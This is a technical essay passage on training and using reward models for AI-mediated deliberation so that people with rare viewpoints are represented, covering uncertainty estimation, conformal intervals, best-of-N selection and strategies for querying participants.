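All of these remedies except individual models require developers to identify during training who holds a rare view. They need this to decide whom to recruit, whose pairs to multiply when reweighting, and which specialist to use in PAFO. This was easy in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, because they could compute how widely each user's preferences were shared or had assigned the preferences themselves. The exact cutoff seems to matter little, since PAFO improved on P-RLHF whether they put 10%, 15% or 20% of users in the minority. However, they warn that if the groups are badly constructed, the people who most need help might not get it.

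Real data usually come with labels such as country, age or religion, and a person with unusual views may share every label with people who think differently. If the model predicts 80% of choices correctly for 99 members of a group and 20% for the hundredth, the group's average is 79.4%. Group-robust training would not detect the problem, and giving the group more weight would mostly increase the influence of the other 99.

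Treating every person as a separate group does not solve this, because who looks worst off then depends on chance. Suppose the model is 80% accurate for each of 1,000 people, and the developer has 20 test pairs from each person. The lowest measured accuracy will very likely be 50% or less. Max-min training would concentrate on the person with that score, who may have no unusual views.

### Methods that need no group labels

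A developer without group labels can infer the groups from users' choices. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each user to the model that best fits their choices, retrain each model on its users' choices, and repeat. After four rounds, this had sorted all their simulated users correctly. The developer must still know which choices came from the same person and set the number of clusters. The simulated users also came from two groups of equal size. If only 1% of users held one of the views and there were only two clusters, dividing the other 99% would probably lower the loss more than separating the 1%.

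*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts this alternation to sparse data, with 30 users and 50 answers from each. Its method grouped users better than several alternatives that first fitted a model to each person and then clustered the results. Pooling answers within a cluster presumably helps because one person's 50 answers provide little information. But a person who resembles nobody else either joins the nearest cluster or forms a cluster of one, with a model fitted to only 50 answers.

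The model can also do without fixed groups. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train several reward models for robot movements, called experts, and learn how to mix their scores for each example. A penalty keeps the examples from all going to the same expert. If the penalty encourages equal use, however, a system with eight experts would aim to give each about an eighth of the data, so a view held by 1% of people would be unlikely to get its own expert. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains one model to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices, without dividing people into groups. This suits a mediator that meets strangers, provided the training population included enough unusual people for the model to learn to recognize one.

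The method that needs the least information is pairwise calibration, from Halpern and colleagues, which works without records of which answers came from the same rater. It trains an ensemble of weighted reward models so that the weighted share of models ranking text A above text B matches the share of raters who prefer A. The first model fits the raters' votes, and each later model fits the error that remains. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the votes more closely than any single model that always picks a winner could, and the gains leveled off at around six models.

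A small ensemble can leave out a rare view with little increase in error. Dropping a view held by 2% of raters changes the predicted shares by about 0.02 wherever its holders disagree with everyone else, which adds only about 0.0004 to the mean squared error. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/*ε* models are enough to bring the error down to *ε*. For an error of 0.0004, that guarantee requires about 2,500 models, up to a constant factor, although a smaller ensemble may also achieve it. They also prove that an ensemble can exclude extreme outliers with limited loss of calibration. They consider this an advantage because an extreme reward model could give high scores to behavior that most people would reject, but for a mediator, the outlier may be one of the participants.

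Some of the votes also have to come from people who hold the rare view. With four raters per pair, about as many as in one of the datasets with human raters, 92% of pairs would have no rater who holds a view shared by 2% of people. Even perfect vote shares would not identify the dissenters. If 5% of raters reject one draft and 5% reject another, the data would be the same whether they were the same people or entirely different ones. The ensemble can therefore represent that some people disagree, but a mediator would still need to find out whether a given participant is one of them.

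## Selecting statements with uncertainty taken into account

A mediator will have little evidence about some participants, no matter how a developer trains the reward model. If the model also estimated how reliable each prediction is, the mediator could avoid drafts whose high scores depend mainly on unreliable predictions. This helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high for the people whose approval the model predicts incorrectly.

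### Ways to estimate uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same draft for the same participant. The mediator uses the average of their scores as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the seed for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from general text. This made the models more diverse, but it takes a lot of compute. Ensembles that share one network need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some whose models differ only in their final layers and others whose models differ in small sets of added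 parameters, and cites a comparison in which the added parameters gave better protection against overoptimization.

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between a person's scores, so two models could predict the same choices while one scores every draft three points higher. The standard deviation would then be large even though the predicted choices were identical. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

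A Bayesian final layer needs only one network. It replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a probability distribution over weights. If φ is the vector that the network computes from the question, the opinion and the draft, and Σ is the covariance of the weights, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$$

Training data reduce Σ in the directions they cover, so the variance stays high for unusual vectors. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for lightweight estimates that work with an already trained reward model, because ensembles take extra memory and computation. But the final layer receives only φ, so if φ is nearly the same for someone who opposes a smoking ban because of a rite and someone who opposes it because they value privacy, the variance will be equally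 low for both.

A model can also predict a distribution over scores, such as a probability for each of the seven ratings. If half of the people with a certain opinion rated a draft 2 and the other half rated it 6, this model can assign probability to both ratings, while one trained to predict the average would output 4.

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors. The developer sets aside *n* ratings that the model has not trained on, measures the error of each prediction, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% intervals, the margin is the error at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 ratings, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 points, a prediction of 5.5 becomes an interval from 3.7 to the top of the scale. Such intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, however poor the model is. This guarantee requires the new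 ratings to be exchangeable with those set aside, as random draws from one population would be. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) applies the same procedure to choices between texts, under the same condition.

### Missing evidence and inconsistent people

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little evidence, but people's inconsistent ratings also cause prediction errors. Suppose the prediction errors for two participants both have a variance of 2.25. For the first, erratic rating accounts for 2.0 of the variance and the model's lack of evidence accounts for 0.25. For the second, these amounts are reversed. Only the second case is a reason for caution about the model. The model already has a good estimate of the first participant's average approval, so switching to another draft would not make the choice safer. Repeated ratings, like those Bakker and colleagues collected, can separate the two sources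 of error. If a person's inconsistency is independent from one rating to the next, the variance it causes is half the variance of the difference between the two ratings.

Epistemic uncertainty also depends on which evidence is missing. In the earlier example, 5% of the people who write a paragraph like participant 5's would object to excluding people on benefits. With enough data, the members of an ensemble would nearly agree on that figure, but there would still be a 5% chance that participant 5 objects. A predicted distribution would include that chance but would not separate it from people's inconsistency.

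The spread of an ensemble can also reflect disagreement among raters rather than uncertainty in the model. Halpern and colleagues train their ensemble so that its models disagree as often as the raters do. More votes would make the estimated share of raters on each side more precise without reducing the spread. A mediator that subtracted this spread from the scores would penalize controversial drafts, including those whose approval the ensemble predicts accurately.

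*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* estimates an uncertainty for each user that reflects both how little data the user has and how varied their tastes are. In its examples, a user with three consistent choices had an uncertainty of 0.75, and one with ten choices spread over five styles had 0.56. The number alone does not show whether more data would help.

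### The lower-confidence rule

A cautious mediator can replace each predicted approval with a lower value. If the model predicts *μ* with standard deviation *s*, the lower-confidence score is

$$L = \mu - k s$$

where *k* sets the amount of caution. The mediator then applies its aggregation rule to these scores. In the example below, the other four participants' scores are equal for all three statements, so the choice depends on the fifth. Statement C says little more than that the question is difficult.

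| Statement | Predicted approval | Standard deviation | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 4.9 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| C | 4.3 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Selecting by the plain mean gives A. With *k* = 1, B scores 4.6 and A scores 4.0, and B scores higher for any *k* above 0.5. If the fifth participant would actually rate A at 2, choosing B avoids giving them a statement they dislike.

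The penalty works better when applied to each person's prediction than to the group's mean. Suppose the other members' predictions all have a standard deviation of 0.5 for both A and B, with independent errors. In a group of five, a mediator that subtracts one standard deviation of the group mean still selects B. In a group of 20, it selects A, because the other 19 members' uncertainty obscures most of the difference between the uncertain member's standard deviations for A and B.

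### When the penalty changes nothing, or favors vague drafts

If the model is equally uncertain about someone's reaction to every draft, the penalty lowers all that person's scores by the same amount, which does not change the winner under the mean or the Schulze method. This happens with the conformal procedure above, which gives every prediction the same margin, and may happen when a person's paragraph is too short to reveal much about them. Under the minimum rule, an equal penalty can change the winner, but only by giving more influence to the person whose predictions are least reliable.

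The mediator therefore needs an estimate of the uncertainty in the score differences between drafts. There can be good evidence that a participant prefers B to A even when it is unclear whether they rate generously or strictly. With an ensemble, the developer can subtract each model's average score for that participant across the 16 drafts before calculating the spread between models. This also removes arbitrary differences between the models' zero points.

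A stronger penalty favors drafts that draw predictable reactions. Statement C ranks above A when *k* = 1, although its predicted approval is 1.2 points lower, and above B once *k* exceeds 3. Vague statements probably have small standard deviations, because they are common and few people feel strongly about them.

The rule can also discard drafts that people would like more than the model predicts. A draft that describes the tobacco rite respectfully might delight the people who practice it, but the training data would contain few drafts like it. The model's uncertainty would therefore be high, and the penalty could remove the only draft that suited them.

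### Errors the model makes with confidence

The rule fails when the model predicts, with low uncertainty, that a dissenter shares the majority's view. If the model predicted that the fifth participant would rate statement A 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the score with *k* = 1 would be 5.2, and the rule would select A even if the participant's true rating were 2.

Such errors can occur even in a model whose uncertainty is correct on average. In the earlier shrinkage example, people's true values had a variance of 1 and single observations had a variance of 20. After five observations, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.89 for everyone, because it depends on the number of observations and not on how unusual the person is. A 90% interval therefore extends 1.47 to each side of the estimate. For someone three standard deviations from the population mean, the estimate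 is too close to the mean by 2.4 on average, and the interval contains their true value only about 1% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for someone exactly at the mean.

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* can make the same mistake. It weights several shared reward functions, one per preference style, by how closely each style matches the user. The variance of a predicted choice is the weighted disagreement between these functions. If the method matches a user entirely to one style, the variance is zero, even if the match is wrong.

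Ensembles have a related weakness, because members trained on the same data share its gaps. If nobody in the data burns tobacco as part of a rite, all five models may make the same wrong prediction about people who do. Training each model on a different random sample of raters would help if at least one rater held the view. Sampling with replacement leaves each rater out of about 37% of samples, so the models would tend to disagree on predictions that depended on that rater. Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because smaller training sets produced worse models.

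### What the experiments found

Coste and colleagues tested two cautious rules in Gao and colleagues' setup, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. One rule used the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracted half the variance from the mean. Neither led to overoptimization with up to 12,500 candidates, even when the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. Simple averaging did lead to overoptimization with the reversed labels. But the researchers reversed labels at random, whereas a person with a rare viewpoint consistently differs from the majority on the same kinds of choice. All five models in the ensemble could learn the majority's answer on those choices and show no disagreement.

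Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, were less optimistic. Their 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. In a summarization task, texts selected by a single model beat those of the unoptimized generator 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models with different pretraining raised this to 90%. Also penalizing disagreement between the models added little, which suggests that their diversity mattered more than the penalty.

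Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the members of an ensemble shared. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble trained to reward helpfulness, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. They explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

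In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unfamiliar a response is instead of using an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then use the network's error on a new response as the uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after selection from 512 candidates.

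| Task | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is, and a mediator's reward model is more reliable for some participants than for others. A single *k* tuned on average results would probably be too low for people with rare viewpoints. But raising *k* for them would favor familiar group statements, which suit typical groups. Familiarity is a better guide in mathematics, where familiar responses are often correct. The tasks in the experiment also have the same right answer for everyone, so they do not test predictions about individuals.

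*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* tests personalized predictions. Compared with an ordinary reward model, its method reduced average calibration error by 39% on Personal-LLM and by 68% on PRISM, from 0.084 to 0.027, but increased it slightly in one of two tests on summaries of Reddit posts. Personalization may account for part of the gain, since the ordinary model lacks it. The paper also divided new PRISM users into three groups by estimated uncertainty and found that its method was more accurate than its competitors in each. However, high uncertainty about a user does not necessarily mean that the user has rare preferences, and none of these experiments measured calibration or coverage separately for people with rare preferences.

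### Intervals that hold only on average

The coverage of an interval is how often it contains the true value. An overall coverage of 90% can hide much lower coverage for a small group. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If overall coverage is exactly 90% and a group makes up a share *q* of the population, then

$$c_{\text{group}} = 0.9 - \frac{1-q}{q}\,\big(c_{\text{rest}} - 0.9\big)$$

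where *c* stands for coverage. In one dataset of molecules, the larger class was 3.26 times the size of the smaller one and had a coverage of 98.1%, which implies 63.6% for the smaller class. The trade-off is steeper for rarer groups. If 1% of people hold a view and coverage for everyone else is 90.5%, coverage for that 1% is only 40.5%.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 Americans had answered a five-level question about the effects of AI, using 66 other items from the same survey. Their conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers, contained the real answer 90.5% of the time. This coverage was 86.7% for Black college graduates and 92.3% for the best-covered of the 12 combinations of race and education. Even with the 66 other items, the sets contained 3.24 of the five answers on average, compared with 3.74 for a model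 that had no information about the respondent.

Group-conditional coverage means that intervals contain the actual rating 90% of the time within each group. The usual method calculates a separate margin from each group's calibration cases. The developer must define the groups in advance, know which one a new participant belongs to, and have calibration cases exchangeable with that group's future members. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases from each group. With fewer, the formula requires an error larger than any observed, so the interval has to include every possible rating. With exactly nine, the margin is the largest observed error. Finding nine people with a view that 1% of the population shares would require recruiting about 900 people at random.

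When Rafe and Das used separate margins, average coverage rose to 92.5% for Black college graduates and was at least 89.7% for all 12 groups. But these are averages over 100 random divisions of the data. Within a single division, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups grew from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points on average. Rafe and Das conclude that separate margins do not reliably fix the problem, since some groups had fewer than 50 calibration cases. Part of the gap is due to chance in the test, because coverage measured on 45 people has a standard error of more than four points. Still, a mediator would have only one calibration set, so the margin for a small group could easily be too narrow or too wide. Shrinkage, which here meant blending each group's margin with the overall one, reduced the gap only to 13.3 points.

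Other methods adjust the margin to a person's characteristics rather than using fixed groups. *TabReliBench* (2026) tested several of these methods on tabular data and found that none consistently restored coverage in the worst-covered part of the data.

Selection creates a further problem because only one of 16 drafts, or 6%, wins, so intervals could contain the true approval for 90% of all drafts and still miss it for every winner. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) addresses this problem for decisions in general. Its method calibrates only on past cases in which the recorded action matches the one the decision rule would choose, and reweights them to resemble new cases. A mediator could calibrate only on ratings of winning drafts, although this would leave even fewer ratings from people with rare viewpoints.

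### Alternatives to a penalty

A mediator can limit *N* without estimating anyone's uncertainty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in unfavorable cases, the loss from best-of-*N* selection is at least proportional to

$$\min\{1,\ \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}\}$$

where *ε*² is the reward model's mean squared error. The proof uses a bad text that the model overrates and that is more likely to appear among the candidates as *N* grows. If *ε* is twice as large for people with rare viewpoints, they reach the same bound with a quarter as many candidates, such as four instead of 16. The paper also proposes a selection method that keeps the chosen texts close to what the generator normally produces. According to Yu and colleagues, it prevents the decline at high *N* but seldom beats ordinary best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N*. Choosing *N* for the worst-served people would mean fewer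 good drafts for everyone else.

Another option is to show people a range of outputs from the different models in an ensemble, as Halpern and colleagues suggest. In the example with the fifth participant, the mediator could show both A and B and let the group decide. It could also reserve a place for a draft that a participant might like very much, even though the prediction is uncertain, and choose that draft by adding the standard deviation to the prediction instead of subtracting it. This would keep some of the unusual drafts that a penalty for uncertainty removes.

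Finally, the mediator can select a statement but decline to call it a consensus. Suppose a consensus requires everyone's approval to be at least 4, the neutral point, and assume the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve. The chance that the fifth participant's approval is at least 4 is 84% for A and 99.9% for B. An organizer who required 99% for each member could call B a consensus if the other four also met that requirement. Requiring only 95% would be too lenient, because five members with independent 95% chances have only a 77% chance of all reaching 4. For A, the organizer could report that four members are likely to approve and that the fifth member's position is unclear.

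If the mediator declines to claim consensus because the prediction for one member is uncertain, that member should keep the same weight in the choice of statement. Otherwise, people would lose influence just because the model predicts their views poorly. If most predictions are as uncertain as those of Rafe and Das, the mediator could also rarely claim a consensus before people had seen the statement. The check would still miss confident errors. If the model predicted 5.5 for A with a standard deviation of 0.3, the statement would pass, and only the fifth participant's own answer could reveal the error.

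## Asking the participants themselves

Asking participants directly can reveal errors that a model makes with confidence. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents ranked 22 candidate questions by average answer fairly well, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking from real people. But they predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than White respondents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. The simulated respondents agreed with each other more than real people do, so the spread of their answers would have been a poor warning of this error.

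A mediator can only ask a few questions, and which errors they can correct depends partly on when it asks them.

### What people can correct at each stage

Before drafting, the mediator can ask clarifying questions. In the house-price group, it could have asked participant 5 whether people on benefits should qualify for the subsidy, and both the generator and the reward model could have used the answer. Choosing the right questions is difficult, however. If the model treats every opponent of a smoking ban as someone who values privacy, the mediator is unlikely to ask about religious rites. An open question, such as what would make the participant reject a statement they otherwise agreed with, avoids this problem but takes more effort to answer.

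Once there are drafts, participants can rate a few finalists. Their ratings correct the predictions for those drafts but can't recover drafts that the predictor has removed. The Habermas Machine keeps one draft from each of four batches of 16. Suppose one draft in every batch would suit a participant with a rare viewpoint, and the predictions contain no information about which one. The chance that at least one of the four finalists suits this participant is 23%. It is lower still if the model predicts the ratings of a typical group member for this participant and ranks those drafts near the bottom. The organizer could add a randomly chosen draft to the finalists or let participants propose their own statements.

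Written critiques can restore content that was lost with the discarded drafts, because participants choose what to mention. For example, someone who burns tobacco as part of a rite can explain that it is not a bad habit. In the Habermas Machine, critiques gave minorities in the group more than proportional weight in the revised statements, but the same reward model still chose among the revisions. The mediator could therefore also ask each critic whether the new version resolves their objection.

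A mediator can also show participants its predictions and let them make corrections. In the earlier example with statements A and B, the model predicted that the fifth member would rate A at 5.5, but the true rating was 2. If that member corrected the number, the product and minimum rules would switch to B. The mean would still select A, but the organizer would know that A was not a consensus. If the mediator also shows predictions for drafts it is about to discard, a correction can save one of them. People may stay close to a number they have just seen, so the mediator should ask for a rating before revealing its prediction.

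A final vote comes too late to improve the text, but it can stop the organizer from misreporting who supports it. The organizer can publish the result and let anyone who disagrees attach a short dissent that the mediator does not edit. Members who don't vote should not count as supporters.

### Which answers are worth asking for

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a question to a participant, it is

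$$\text{value} = P(\text{the answer changes the choice}) \times \text{average gain when it does}$$

Suppose again that the fifth member will rate A at either 2 or 5.5, the other four will rate A at 6, and everyone will rate B at 5. The mediator uses the minimum rule and can ask the fifth member for their rating of A. The table shows how much asking is worth at different probabilities that the rating is 2.

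| Probability of a 2 | Choice without asking | Chance that the answer changes it | Gain if it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | 0% | – | 0 |
| 5% | A | 5% | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 14% | A | 14% | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| 50% | B | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | B | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The question is worth most at about 14%, where the mediator is close to switching from A to B. At 50%, the model is most uncertain about the answer, but the mediator has already chosen the safer statement, so the member can gain only half a point.

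In the table, the gains are the same for the group's lowest rating and for the fifth member. They can differ under other rules, so an organizer who wants to protect people with rare viewpoints should count the gain or loss to the person being asked. If the choice is made by mean rating, no answer from the fifth member can change it, so asking them has zero value by this measure, even though they may dislike A. Their answer would still show whether the organizer could honestly call A a consensus, which is a separate reason to ask.

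The first row shows a problem for every method that calculates the value of asking from the model's own probabilities. If the model is certain that the fifth member will like A, the calculated value is zero and the mediator doesn't ask, even though this is the most useful question it could have asked if the prediction is wrong.

### Asking the uncertain, the random or everyone

A simpler strategy is to question the person whose predicted approval is most uncertain. This focuses questions on people the model has little evidence about, but it can waste them on erratic raters or on drafts with no chance of winning. It also misses predictions that are confident but wrong.

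*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for choosing both the questions and the people to ask, using simulations with real survey data. In each round, the method picked the question expected to most reduce the total uncertainty about people's other answers. It then sorted people into clusters, asked the person at the center of each, and used a neural network to estimate everyone else's answers. Choosing questions this way worked better than choosing them at random. On a US election survey, with 10% of people answering in each round, the full method was 13% to 17% more accurate in relative terms than the best alternative.

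In one comparison, raising the share of people asked from 10% to 50% increased average accuracy only from 48.8% to 50.7%. For the 5% of people whose predictions depended most on real answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 56.1%. Some of this difference is due to how Ding and colleagues selected those people, but it shows that average accuracy can be a poor measure of the benefit of asking more people. Their method could also miss rare viewpoints, because a question informative about only one unusual person adds little to the total, and that person is unlikely to be at the center of a cluster.

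Random checks do not depend on the model's estimates at all. If a share *e* of predictions is badly wrong, the chance that *n* independent random checks find at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

If 10% of predictions are badly wrong (*e* = 10%), 20 checks (*n* = 20) have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are badly wrong, 20 checks have an 18% chance, and it takes about 210 to reach 88%. Finding no errors in 20 checks is weak reassurance, since this would happen about one time in 20 even if 14% of predictions were badly wrong.

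The checks should cover many people. If an auditor examines many groups and all the badly wrong predictions concern the same 10% of participants, asking 20 random participants one question each gives an 88% chance of reaching someone affected. Asking two random participants ten questions each gives only a 19% chance.

Asking every member to rate the same number of drafts guarantees this coverage within a group. Suppose five members each have 16 predicted ratings, and the model is badly wrong on eight of participant 5's and none of the others'. If every member rates four randomly chosen drafts, the chance of finding at least one error is 96%. A fixed quota also gives everyone the same opportunity to correct the model, which matters in a process that claims to treat people equally. But most of the ratings will confirm predictions that were already good.

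These strategies work better together. A mediator could start by asking each person about one or two random drafts, then choose the remaining questions by their calculated value. If a random check exposed a large error, the mediator could lower its confidence in all its predictions for that person, which would raise the calculated value of asking them more questions.

### Choosing questions to help the worst-served

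*Who Should We Listen to More?* turns the choice of whom to ask into an optimization problem. A developer has AI-generated predictions of many people's choices and can replace a limited number with real answers. The paper measures how accurately the resulting data represent person *i* by

$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j:(i,j)\notin S} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2\big]$$

where *S* is the set of questions asked, *M* is the number of choices per person, *p̂_ij* is the predicted probability and *Y_ij* is the real choice, coded as 0 or 1. A question that the person has answered adds no error. The paper's method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), then tries to maximize

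$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i(S)+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

with a logarithm in place of the fraction when *ρ* is zero. The weights *w_i* let the developer favor particular people, and *ε* is a small positive constant. With equal weights and *ρ* = 1, the objective is average accuracy. Lower values of *ρ* favor people who are currently represented badly, in the same way as a higher *α* in Bakker and colleagues' welfare functions. In the experiments, which used *ρ* = −5 and *ε* = 0.5, a small improvement for someone at 0.77 counted about 1.8 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.90.

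A theorem in the paper shows why average accuracy may be the wrong goal. Suppose a developer can afford to ask only one question, which would raise accuracy to 1 for whichever of two people is asked. Accuracy starts at 0.6 for person 1 and 0.3 for person 2, and the application requires 1 for person 1 and at least 0.3 for person 2. Asking person 1 meets both requirements. But asking person 2 gives a higher average (0.8 instead of 0.65), so a developer who maximizes the average doesn't meet the requirement for person 1.

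The theorem also guarantees that if every group's requirement can be met within the budget, there are positive weights for which at least one optimal choice of questions meets them all. It assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group and that each requirement concerns a group's average accuracy, so a person whose view is rare within their own group could still be represented badly. The theorem doesn't give the developer a way to find the weights without knowing the true errors.

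WAPA estimates the errors by comparing the original model's predictions with the average prediction of three larger language models, then repeatedly picks the question with the highest estimated gain. The paper proves that this finds the best set of questions for the estimated objective, but the estimates may be wrong. If all the models give a choice a probability of 95%, the estimated error is 0.05, compared with 0.25 when they all give it 50%. If the person makes the other choice in the 95% case, the actual error is 0.90, but WAPA would have ranked that question near the bottom.

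The main experiments used synthetic people whose preferences a language model had labeled. Selecting a question revealed the stored label, so no human answered during the test. The table gives accuracy, defined above, as a percentage for the collection of African personas when 20% of the choices had been revealed. The methods weighted everyone equally and maximized the average.

| How the questions were chosen | All personas | Worst-served 10% |
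|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Where the original model was most uncertain | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| With all the labels known in advance | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Asking at random removed 20% of the total error, as expected from revealing 20% of the labels, while WAPA removed 47%. For the worst-served 10%, asking where the model was most uncertain did no better than asking at random. The two strategies were also within about 0.6 points of each other for this group in the other three main collections.

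WAPA did better mainly because it estimated more accurately where the errors were. Lowering *ρ* from 1 to −5 with equal weights improved accuracy for the worst-served by at most 0.3 points. Giving a chosen group extra weight had a larger effect. With *ρ* = 1, doubling the weight of a random 10% of personas gave them more than a third of the questions and raised their accuracy by 9 to 10 points, but lowered accuracy for the worst-served overall. Protecting the wrong group can therefore leave less help for people outside it who hold rare viewpoints.

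The paper also describes language models trained on the mixture of revealed and AI-generated labels. With the setting that favored both the chosen group and badly represented people, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have given. The gains extended to personas absent from the training data. Human raters later judged whether some of the models' responses suited the personas, but the personas were invented. A test for mediators would need answers from the people whose views the model predicts.

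### How much a few answers reveal

A mediator can also use a person's answers to improve its predictions for drafts that person has not read. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPO needed only 30 to 300 preference pairs from a new user to come close to individually trained models. But the users were simulated and never contradicted themselves, and the result comes from one dataset. On another dataset, in which users had directly opposed tastes, GPO failed to learn individual preferences, and more training data didn't help.

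A deliberation can produce nearly thirty pairs per participant, but they contain much less information than that many separate choices. In the main evaluation by Bakker and colleagues, each participant rated eight statements per question, which makes 28 possible pairs, all from the same eight judgments about one topic. A participant who rates only four finalists provides six pairs.

Higashi (2026) found in *The shape of individual differences in judgment* that 10 to 20 answers from a person can be enough to improve predictions of that person's judgments. The study used ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people rated things like faces, artworks and jokes. For artworks, 20 ratings from a new person raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.09 compared with a model of the whole population, and 100 ratings raised it by 0.12.

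In the artwork data, Higashi placed people along a scale from preferring abstract works to preferring figurative ones. The average was misleading for the 28% who were on the opposite side from the population as a whole, though this share was much smaller when a different sample rated the same artworks. A few ratings can identify someone on the opposite side if the model already includes the scale on which they differ. Ratings help much less when someone cares about something the model does not represent, such as whether a statement respects a religious rite. None of the datasets concerned policy opinions.

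### Correcting predictions with a small sample

In a large consultation, a small number of real answers can correct an average over many predictions. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a mediator predicts how *N* people would rate a statement and asks *n* randomly chosen people for their real ratings. If *f* is a predicted rating and *y* a real one, the corrected estimate of average approval is

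$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

For example, the predictions for 10,000 residents might average 5.2. If 100 of them rate the statement and their ratings average 0.6 points below the model's predictions for them, the corrected estimate is 4.6. The correction works even when the model is biased, because the sample measures the bias.

How much the predictions add depends on their accuracy. If they explain a share *R*² of the variation in people's ratings and *N* is very large, *n* real answers are about as informative as *n*/(1 − *R*²) answers without predictions. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested this on 83 questions from two US surveys. When estimating averages, models trained on survey data made 100 answers about as informative as 107 to 112 without predictions, and the best language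 models made them about as informative as 103. *R*² must therefore have been low for most questions, but the predictions still made the estimates slightly more precise without adding bias.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* reports that around 100 human answers were enough to bring estimates for a population and its subpopulations within 5% of the true values. It notes that the guarantee covers the corrected estimates, not individual model-generated responses.

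Suppose the model is right for 95% of people and three points too high for the 5% with a rare viewpoint. In a large sample, the average correction is −0.15 points, which makes the overall estimate accurate. Subtracting 0.15 from each person's prediction would still leave the 5% overestimated by 2.85 points, and would make everyone else's predictions 0.15 points too low.

Separate corrections for each group would help if the organizer could identify the groups and collect enough answers from each. For a view held by 1% of people, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable in very small subgroups. The method has little use in a mediated group of five, because if all five members rate a statement, the organizer already knows their average approval.

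The sample must also be random, or the organizer must adjust for how likely each person was to be asked. If the mediator asks only people whose predicted approval is uncertain, the average error for them may differ from the average for everyone else. An organizer who wants to correct the average and also help individuals therefore needs to ask some people at random as well as the targeted ones.

### Costs and possible replies

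Targeted questions can create extra work for people who are outnumbered. If the model predicts four members' approval well and the fifth's badly, the fifth may have to keep explaining themselves while the others wait. The mediator can limit this by asking everyone the same number of questions, chosen separately for each person. Answering further questions should be optional and paid. If someone declines to answer, the mediator should keep their weight in the decision and treat their approval as unknown.

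Long questionnaires also tire people and make some drop out. Ding and colleagues cite this burden as one reason surveys are usually short. A tired participant may give every draft the same rating, which could make a model wrongly predict that they are indifferent. The mediator should ask the most valuable questions early, spread the random checks across the group, and stop when another answer is unlikely to improve the result enough to justify the effort. This stopping rule should not cancel the random checks, because the model will often estimate their value as close to zero.

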